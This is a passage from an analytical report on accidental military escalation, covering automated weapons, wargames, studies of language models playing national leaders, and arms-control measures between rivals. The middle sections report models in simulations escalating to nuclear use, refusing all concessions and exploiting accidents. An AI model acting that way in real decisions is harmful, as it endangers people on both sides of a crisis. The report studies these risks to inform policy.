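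Rivals also make a different kind of mistake, which is to misjudge each other's intentions. A Patriot crew needs to know whether an aircraft is friendly, and a working transponder can show this. A crew watching a rival's aircraft in peacetime already knows that it isn't friendly, but IFF can't show whether it is about to attack. Better identification equipment could therefore prevent most friendly fire but do little to prevent the misunderstandings that might start a war.

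Communication links between rivals are less useful than links between allies, even when they work. Scharre points out that during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, Moscow could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles. The Americans would have said no either way, so Moscow would have learned very little from the answer. An ally's denial is much more informative, because the ally has no reason to attack.

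Accidents between allies are least useful as a guide to the consequences of accidents between rivals. When CENTCOM announced that Kuwaiti forces had shot down three American fighters, it thanked those forces for their efforts in the same statement. Britain did not take the loss of its Tornado as a sign that the United States was starting a war. If Iranian forces had shot down the same three jets on a quiet day, few people in Washington would have assumed it was a mistake. In the invented example above, accidents between rivals are one-hundredth as common as accidents between allies, but if each does 1,000 times as much harm on average because it may lead to fighting, they still do ten times as much harm overall.

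The mechanisms themselves transfer better to rival militaries, though not equally well. Wrong assumptions and shared inputs cause trouble whether the two sides are allies or rivals, and secrecy makes wrong assumptions harder to find. Rivals also break links on purpose, as Russia does when it jams satellite navigation. The arithmetic of feedback is the same for enemies as for booksellers, but there are no public figures for how strongly one military's systems respond to another's. The known accidents between rivals, such as the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 and the *Vincennes* shootdown, mostly involved people who misread what they saw. There appears to be no public record of two rivals' automatic weapons triggering each other, which may mean that this is unlikely, or only that few such weapons have met so far.

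## Whether automated systems would escalate a crisis by themselves

Several analysts expect rivals' automated weapons to start triggering each other as armed forces automate more of their decisions. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warned that accidents could make conflicts "spiral out of control" once machines fight faster than people can think. Others expect automation to calm some crises, because a government faces less pressure to retaliate when it loses a drone than when a pilot is killed.

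### The flash-war argument step by step

Picture two rival warships a few kilometres apart during a crisis. A flash war between them would need four things to happen.

1. One ship's software detects something and wrongly classifies it as an attack.
2. The ship fires without asking anyone, because its commander authorised this response in advance.
3. The other ship's software detects the shot and fires back, also under an advance authorisation.
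4. Several more rounds follow before an officer on either ship can work out what is happening and stop it.

Only the initial classification has to be wrong. From then on, both ships really are under attack, and each is following a rule that its commander could reasonably justify.

The damage depends on how many rounds fit into the time a person needs. If a round takes *C* seconds and human review takes *H* seconds, about *H*/*C* rounds pass without supervision. Feedback makes an exchange grow only if the product of the two sides' response rates, *g*, is above 1. By the time anyone intervenes, the exchange has grown by a factor of

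*g*<sup>*H*/*C*</sup>.

The same pair of rules can be harmless or disastrous depending on how long each round takes. If human review takes two minutes and each round multiplies the exchange by a *g* of 1.5, ten-second rounds allow 12 rounds before the review ends, and the exchange grows about 130-fold. One-minute rounds allow only two, and the exchange slightly more than doubles. If a round takes half an hour, an officer can stop the exchange before the other side replies.

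Ammunition limits how long an automated gun can keep firing. The Phalanx, which many warships carry as their last defence against missiles, holds about 1,550 rounds and fires 75 a second, so it runs out after about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

### Which steps real weapons satisfy

| System | Detects by itself | Acts without approval | Would set off an automatic reply | Faster than human review |
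|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Yes | Yes, in automatic mode | Unlikely, since it shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft | Yes |
| Patriot battery | Yes | Yes, in automatic mode | Unlikely, for the same reason | Often |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | Yes | Yes, after people launch it | No known case | In the final dive, though the search can last hours |
| Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" for nuclear retaliation | Yes | Reportedly not | Unknown | No |
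| Automatic cyber defences | Yes | Yes, to block traffic | Unlikely, since they mostly act on their owner's network | Yes |

Automatic detection and advance authorisation have existed for decades, but a crisis would escalate by itself only if the rival's systems also replied automatically. Most automatic weapons would not trigger such a reply, because they shoot at the incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it. A Phalanx gun can hit targets only out to a couple of kilometres, so the rival's ship is usually out of range.

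Counter-battery radars trace a shell back to the gun that fired it. An army could, without much new technology, connect these radars directly to its own guns so that the guns return fire automatically. If both sides did this, one stray shell could start an artillery duel that nobody had ordered.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes Perimeter as a fast and automated system for launching nuclear weapons, but according to former Soviet officers, a crew in a bunker had to make the final decision. Edward Snowden said in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically against cyberattacks. The agency has not publicly confirmed this.

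### Where speed decides

The case for automatic fire is strongest in close-range air defence. A ship's radar may not detect a sea-skimming missile until it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds at 280 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 800 metres per second, so a crew that spends a minute checking may respond too late.

Speed also matters in defending computer networks. In January 2003 the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Cyber retaliation is usually much slower, because an attacker may need weeks or months to get into a well-defended network. But code that one side has already planted in the other's systems, as Danzig recommends, could act immediately.

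Speed matters much less between countries whose nuclear missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive. Responding two minutes sooner gains little, and a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours later. People used the warning time to catch the Cold War false alarms, so automating the response would remove a proven safeguard for a small advantage.

Fast weapons might still make a slow crisis more dangerous. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), argued that a state facing autonomous weapons that operate at machine speed would fear a sudden crippling blow and feel pressure to strike first. He also imagined NATO drone swarms attacking Russian air defences in Kaliningrad around 2030. NATO might mean this as an ordinary conventional operation, but Moscow might fear for the nuclear forces that the same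 defences protect. In that scenario people escalate the crisis and have time to think, but faster weapons have made their situation worse.

Laird argues that if one side slows its attacks to leave room for talks, the other side's software, built to exploit every tactical opening, may respond to the pause by advancing. In the formula, *g* would then stay above 1 even though one government was trying to lower it.

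### Wargames with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might change a conventional crisis. Players raised or lowered their weapons' autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also gave reasons to think that crewed forces deter better than uncrewed ones.

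The signalling result is the most worrying. A government that wants to look determined has an incentive to hand control to its machines, and so give up the time it needs to check their classifications, when tension is high and a wrong classification would be most dangerous.

One exploratory game can show that people find a path to war plausible, but not how often real crises would take it, and RAND recommended further games. CSIS complained that nobody had tested the claims about flash wars, which rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames.

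In early 2023, organisers ran two tabletop exercises as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was under threat from a rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other was told they were unknown. The organisers had scripted the rival's moves, which grew more violent in each of three rounds.

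In the opening round, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS concluded that AI does not inherently cause escalation, but found that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms raise the risk of escalation after fighting has begun.

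With so few players, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence. Even if 4 of 15 players in one group and 9 of 14 in the other had chosen a military response, the difference would not have been significant on a standard test. More importantly, people made every decision for the players' side. The experiment usefully tested whether knowing about a rival's AI makes experienced officials more aggressive, but it did not test the effect of machine speed.

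### Language models as national leaders

Since 2023, researchers have put large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the role of decision-maker. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each.

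None of the models significantly reduced tension over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces even in a scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, the average escalation score of GPT-3.5, the most escalatory of the safety-trained models, rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one.

The counts of violent and nuclear actions in Rivera and colleagues' study are more informative than the average escalation score. They gave a nuclear action 60 points, a violent non-nuclear one 28, non-violent escalation 12 and military posturing 4, and subtracted 2 for de-escalation, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 points without using any violence, while Llama 2 averaged 4.44 even though it launched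 conventional attacks and an occasional nuclear strike. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took about three times as many actions. GPT-3.5 scored about the same as GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, although GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions.

All five models are now obsolete. The study is still useful as the design that later researchers copied and argued with.

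### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed rivals. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

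In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. When one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time. If real automated systems behaved like this, the product *g* would probably be above 1.

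GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all, but in eight games with a deadline it escalated much further and won six. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe without time pressure may be dangerous with it. However, if deadlines had no effect, a difference in win rate at least that large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two influences.

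Payne's simulation included accidents. With a small probability, it replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that this had happened. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. In two of the three all-out wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action, and an accident turned it into all-out war. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes limited to the battlefield in the other. Payne describes these wars as the model's own choices in some footnotes, but he makes clear in the main text that they were accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

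The models also tried to exploit their accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity. A human leader who had fired by mistake might instead call to apologise. However, the accident rule only made actions more violent, so the games included no accidents like a missile failing to launch. The two accidental wars in 21 games also don't show how often such wars would really happen, because Payne set the accident rate himself.

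### A larger test with single questions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) questioned eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 situations written by specialists. About half the situations concerned escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some prompts and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

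Nuclear use was rare, at under 2 per cent of the escalation answers for every model. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Repetition explains part of the gap between this result and Payne's games, 95 per cent of which involved nuclear use. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions for the two sides together. At 2 per cent per decision, 31 independent decisions would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 47 per cent of games. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from the situations, since Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, almost never recommended nuclear use in reply to single questions, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline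 games. Testing it only with single questions would have given a badly wrong idea of what it might do in a long crisis.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once will see a confident recommendation and no sign that the answer might change. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking it five times will reveal the disagreement about two times in three. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

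### Cheap ways to reduce escalation

Developers and users can change these tendencies quite easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model that had little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is, cut the score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before each move cut it by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes.

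Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a default setting can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. But they ran each version only ten times, and ten games without a nuclear strike are consistent with a true rate of up to about one game in four. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, and a government that thinks its model gives in too easily may remove the instruction. If a few dozen words can make a model much calmer, a different instruction of similar length can presumably make it more aggressive.

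### Comparisons with people

A high rate of escalation by automated systems is worrying partly because people might escalate less, but few studies have compared the two. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison, using the same crisis for 214 national security experts in 48 teams and for three GPT models that simulated such teams.

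The crisis suits the question because it includes an accident. American warships face a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president uses the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews. The players must then decide what to do next.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. These results do not support a simple claim that models are more aggressive than people. The models also failed to imitate differences between people. Telling GPT that its players were pacifists or "aggressive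 sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions contained hardly any real argument. A government that rehearsed a crisis with such a model would miss the possibility that one stubborn adviser changes the outcome.

The best comparisons between models and human players are also dated, since they tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest studies of newer models included no human players. Nobody can yet say from these studies whether a current model would handle an accidental shooting better or worse than human officials.

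### What the games can and cannot show

Small changes in a prompt can affect a model's choices more than its supposed character does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history between two fictional countries and asked for one final move, changing only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In the benchmark itself, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, found that reminding models of norms strongly reduced escalation.

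Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would not give North Korea and the United States the same advice. The change between languages is harder to defend, because the strategic situation was identical.

The rules of a game can also encourage violence. In the Japanese-language study, only one side had nuclear weapons, and it won immediately if it launched them. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" in a small sample, they chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, often to combine two options or attach a condition.

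The largest difference between Payne's games and current military practice is that the models' choices in the games took effect immediately, while armed forces use language models mainly to summarise information and suggest options. A human commander can reject a reckless suggestion, although automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, weakens this check. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that even advisory systems will be destabilising because they take the place of human empathy and intuition. This is possible, but the games do not test it because they include no officials who read the advice and decide.

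The games also do not test the flash-war argument, because the models had as long as they needed to write out their reasoning and every turn waited for both sides. The games measure how strongly a model responds to an opponent's move. Payne's results suggest that this response can be dangerously strong, and Elbaum and Panter's suggest that users can reduce it. For a flash war to happen, commanders would also have to let the model act within seconds.

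### When the loss of a drone calms a crisis

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and then cancelled them, by his account ten minutes beforehand. He said a general had told him about 150 people would die, which he called disproportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. He also suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

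This is good evidence that the lack of a crew can matter, because Trump himself gave it as a reason for his decision. But he had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran, and he came close to ordering the strikes anyway. The United States also reportedly retaliated for the shootdown with a cyberattack, which was a less dangerous response.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested the idea more systematically in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had national security professionals respond to simulated crises that differed only in whether the other side shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone chose milder responses, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint", and a survey experiment gave similar results. His result is easier to interpret than the Iranian case because only the type of aircraft varied.

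How much restraint a state shows depends on who dies, not on whether a machine was involved. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

Restraint after a loss can also encourage more incidents. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it, and the drone crashed after a collision. CNAS (2024) points out that this would have broken an American–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the Reaper had carried a crew. Governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. If retaliation follows 20 per cent of crewed aircraft shootdowns and only 4 per cent of drone shootdowns, but drones are shot down ten times as often, switching to drones doubles the number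 of retaliations.

Uncrewed forces may also make it easier to start a war deliberately. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation built around a game-theoretic model, concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost and increasing the political benefits of fighting. It describes these effects as marginal and not guaranteed.

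### What would separate the two accounts

The evidence for restraint and the argument for a flash war are compatible so far, because they describe different situations. Trump and Lin-Greenberg's players had time to notice that nobody had died. In a flash war, automated systems would retaliate before anyone could notice. Software that fires on a hostile track would do so even if the aircraft it was defending had no crew, unless someone had programmed it not to.

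An experiment could distinguish between the two claims by varying both whether the lost aircraft had a crew and whether the reply needed a person's approval. Teams would set their systems' rules beforehand and could interrupt an automatic exchange only after a fixed delay. If drones calm crises generally, teams that lose a drone should escalate less than teams that lose a crewed aircraft under both kinds of reply, perhaps because they write milder rules for uncrewed aircraft. If the flash-war argument is right, losing an uncrewed aircraft should lead to less escalation only when a person approves the reply, and automatic exchanges should escalate more as the rounds get shorter.

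Armed forces could collect better evidence without waiting for an incident by running their automatic defences against a simulated copy of those defences. Each test would start with a false track and record whether each reply was larger than the last. If the exchange died out, that would be only partly reassuring, because a rival's software may respond more strongly. The military would learn of a fault in its own rules if the replies grew, and could change those rules immediately.

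## Whether rivals can reduce the risk together

A military can change the rules of its own automatic defences, but it needs a rival's cooperation to change the rival's. This is why Danzig wants the United States to help its opponents control their own technology.

Enemies have a selfish reason to cooperate. In the earlier formula for expected losses, *f* is the chance that a victim mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. The country that had the accident suffers the retaliation, so it gains if the other side's officers get better at recognising accidents. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, describes similar reasoning after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow accepted that a war might come, but wanted it to result from a deliberate decision, not a misunderstanding. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between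 their leaders.

### What stands in the way

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. To explain a malfunction convincingly, a government may have to reveal how the weapon works, and the other side can use that knowledge in a war.

Verification is harder for software than for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside, and they did it by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No instrument can measure whether a program will misfire, and a government could change the program after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, but they see confidence-building measures as a possible alternative.

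A government may also fear that its help will make the rival stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advice on testing would prevent an accident in a rival's air defences. The accident has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost the adviser $500 million, so preventing it saves an expected $10 million a year. But the advice also makes the rival's missiles more reliable, which would cost the adviser an extra $5 billion in a war with a 1 per cent annual chance. That is an expected loss of $50 million a year, which outweighs the saving. If the accident also has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war that costs a trillion dollars, preventing it saves another $200 million a year and the advice is worth giving. People who think that accidents do not start wars have much less reason to help a rival.

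A state might attack and call it an accident. Suppose that 90 per cent of suspicious incidents are accidents and 10 per cent are attacks. If attackers claim an accident as often as states that had a real one, the victim learns nothing from the claim. A prompt notice is more informative because it gives the victim time to prepare, which an attacker would usually want to avoid. If the responsible government sends one after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, a notice lowers the chance that the incident was an attack from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

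However, when no notice comes, the chance of an attack rises to 33 per cent. Once rivals expect prompt notices, an accident that its owner has not yet detected looks more like an attack than it would have without an agreement.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and cut across each other's paths. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier USS *Essex*.

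The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It doesn't limit the number of warships or keep them out of any part of the high seas. Its main rules are about behaviour:

- Ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and ships that are watching another fleet must not endanger or hinder it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
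- Pilots must approach with caution and must not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side must normally give three to five days' warning of activities that endanger ships or aircraft.

Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans resisted, so captains still have to judge what is safe.

The agreement also requires ships to signal their intentions, and the navies worked out a list of special signals to add to the international code. A captain who spoke no Russian could use a few letters to warn a Soviet ship that he was about to launch aircraft, or to ask its course and how it intended to pass. The ban on simulated attacks removes one way for an encounter to escalate, since a crew that sees a gun turn towards it has a reason to aim its own.

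American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review incidents, and sometimes brought photographs and film. Between meetings they complained through naval attachés, which kept most disputes out of the newspapers. The reviews continued even when relations were bad. An American delegation went to Moscow in 1984, the year after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007.

According to an often-quoted American estimate, serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s, after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. These figures may not come from a consistent count, and better relations in the 1970s could explain part of the fall. But by the early 1980s relations were poor again, and the Soviet navy was larger and more active than in the 1960s. The estimate is therefore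 fairly good evidence that the agreement helped, although it doesn't show how much. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success in 1985.

The agreement did not stop every dangerous act. In 1984 the Soviet carrier *Minsk* fired flares at an American frigate. That same year the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* collided with a submerged Soviet submarine, a kind of encounter the agreement hardly covers. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there. Rules of seamanship can prevent careless manoeuvres, but they can't settle a dispute in which a captain has orders to make contact.

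### The American and Chinese versions

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It set up regular meetings but contained no detailed rules of behaviour. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with the American EP-3 near Hainan. A memorandum in 2014 added rules for encounters at sea, which the two governments later extended to aircraft.

Horowitz and Scharre observe that incidents continued despite these agreements. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames the American surveillance flights. The count comes from one party to the dispute, but a rise that large suggests the rules were not working well.

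The main difference from 1972 is that the two sides now want different things. The Soviet Union had a large navy that used the open ocean, so both superpowers wanted their ships to sail there safely. China objects to American military surveillance near its coast, even in waters that the United States regards as open to everyone. A Chinese commander who wants the surveillance flights to stop may see their danger as useful, and better signals would not change his mind.

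China has also used the meetings as a bargaining tool. It cancelled a round of maritime talks in August 2022 in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed only in April 2024, so none took place during one of the tensest periods. Still, no fatal collision between American and Chinese forces has been publicly reported since 2001, though nobody knows whether the talks prevented any.

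An agreement can also reduce the harm from a clash it fails to prevent. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in a disputed valley in the Himalayas, and at least 24 died. Horowitz and Scharre think that earlier agreements probably lowered the death toll by discouraging both sides from using firearms. In the formula, such agreements lower *D*, the damage done by each incident.

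### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

American experience with nuclear safety is the best available test of whether a country will share safety technology with its rivals. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. Soviet engineers did build their own, but it is unclear how much the speech influenced them.

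In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and to maintain and improve their own safeguards. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States supplied Russia with armoured blankets, safer railway wagons and emergency equipment for moving warheads.

Pakistan was a harder case. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to a 2007 New York Times report. The money paid for fences, detectors, night-vision equipment and training. American officials considered offering the locks as well but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

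These cases suggest that an idea is easier to share than a device, because the recipient can build its own version and does not have to trust the donor. The same is probably true of software. A rival might accept advice on how to test an AI system but would have good reason to refuse a finished safety program from the United States, especially if it knew that Danzig had suggested planting code in an opponent's networks.

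Locks are also unusually safe to share because they prevent unauthorized use of a weapon without making it more accurate. Most improvements to targeting software would make weapons both safer and more effective, since a program that stops mistaking airliners for fighters also becomes better at finding fighters. A lock can still have an unwelcome effect if it makes a government feel safe enough to move its weapons out of storage and closer to the front.

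### What Horowitz and Scharre propose

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre listed 13 possible confidence-building measures for military AI. They offered the list for discussion and did not recommend every measure on it. Eight of the measures are ways to talk, set standards or encourage testing.

| Proposal | What it could interrupt | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating norms for responsible use | Pressure to field doubtful systems | Promise care in public and ignore it in practice |
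| Unofficial talks between academics | Wrong assumptions about the other side | Spread misleading claims, though with little effect |
| Talks between militaries | Missing information about a strange manoeuvre | Look for secrets, or cancel the talks as a punishment |
| A code of conduct | Wrong assumptions about the other side's rules | Sign it and cheat while others hold back |
| Public support for testing | Pressure to skip tests | Claim to test and not do it |
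| Openness about test procedures | Fear that a rival is cutting corners | Copy the procedures to build better weapons |
| International test standards | Errors that weak testing would miss | Comply only on paper |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Design errors that both sides make | Use the results in weapons |

Several of these measures depend on governments testing more when they know their rivals are testing. This works for a government that rushes only because it fears its rival will. But in the earlier example, each country did better by fielding early whatever the other did, so knowing that the rival was testing would not remove the temptation to rush. The two countries would need some way to reduce the benefit of rushing.

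The most ambitious proposal is an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement. Its great advantage is that it could avoid the need to inspect software, because a government can see whether a rival's drone boat kept its distance without seeing the boat's code. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old rules for capturing ships in wartime, which governed captains who were out of contact with their governments for months.

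The agreement could require countries to give notice before sending autonomous systems into a disputed area, and provide a way to ask questions when a system behaves oddly. It could also adopt a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only if fired at. If both sides followed the rule and their sensors made no mistakes, the flash war described earlier could not begin. But a program that mistook a flare for a gunshot would fire first even though it was programmed to follow the rule. And no one could order both sides to pause, as the Chicago exchange did with its traders in 2010.

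A state could abuse the agreement by repeatedly sailing just outside the permitted distance to learn what makes the other side's system react. It might then provoke a shot and present itself as the victim. Compliance may also become too dangerous in a war. In the First World War, submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

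The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covers only aircraft with a crew, so it didn't protect the Reaper drone lost over the Black Sea in 2023. This gap would be simple to fix, because extending the rules to drones would not require a definition of autonomy, which diplomats have argued about for more than a decade.

Another proposal is to mark autonomous ships and aircraft with paint, lights or a radio signal that shows how much they can do without a person. This might correct wrong assumptions, such as an officer taking a drone's failure to answer a radio call as a threat when nobody is on board to answer. However, a single label can't describe a drone that steers itself but needs approval to fire, or one that changes mode during a mission. Horowitz and Scharre point out that operators have misunderstood their own systems, so outsiders would probably do worse.

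Governments would be tempted to use false markings. A government could label a remotely controlled drone as autonomous, order it to attack and then blame the software. It could also overstate how much human supervision a drone has. Honest markings have a drawback too, because an enemy could use them to identify which machines it might trick, or which it can shoot down with less fear of retaliation.

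Agreed off-limits areas would prevent some encounters, which lowers *N*, the number of exposures. Demilitarised zones and airliner routes are natural candidates. But the most dangerous places are usually disputed, and a government may refuse to withdraw its drones if that would look like giving up its claim. A government might also propose a ban because its rival depends more on drones there, then fill the area with its own crewed ships. A ban also only affects planned routes. The Ukrainian drones that reached Estonia were probably off course, so an agreement to stay out would not have stopped them.

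The last two proposals concern nuclear weapons. One is a promise that people will control every decision to launch, which would prevent a faulty machine from starting a nuclear war directly. But Horowitz and Scharre say that a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may be quicker to launch on a doubtful warning if it can't rely on automatic retaliation. They think another country's cheating would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already intended to keep people in control. For the same reason, the promise may not change much. A state could also keep the promise only formally, by having an officer approve whatever the computer recommends.

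The other proposal is a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines and similar craft that are meant to return. This would keep a person physically close to the weapon in case software or a radio link failed. The ban would not cover one-way weapons such as missiles, so Russia could argue that Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, is a torpedo and therefore exempt.

### What exists in December 2026

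Governments have made many statements about military AI, but few of them have produced a procedure that an officer could use during an incident.

| Measure | What governments have done | In operation? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China maritime talks (1998) | Resumed meetings in 2024 | Yes |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | More than 50 have endorsed it | Statement only |
| US–China statement on nuclear use (2024) | Both leaders affirmed human control | Statement only |
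| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Experts have met since 2017 | Talks, but no treaty |
| US–China AI-incident channel (September 2026) | Agreed to establish it | No public sign of it |
| US–China memorandum on military crises (September 2026) | Agreed to sign it | Unclear |
| US–China "joint guardrails" on AI (November 2026) | Trump announced them | No published text |

The United States launched the political declaration in February 2023. It is not legally binding. States that endorse it say they will test military AI throughout its life, train users to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These are sensible safeguards for a state's own systems, but no state has to tell another about an accident. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text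 left this out.

The 2024 statement filled part of that gap. At a meeting in Peru that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than their statement. A government could honour the statement and still use AI to detect missiles or advise the president, so Danzig's doubts about a human in the loop would still apply.

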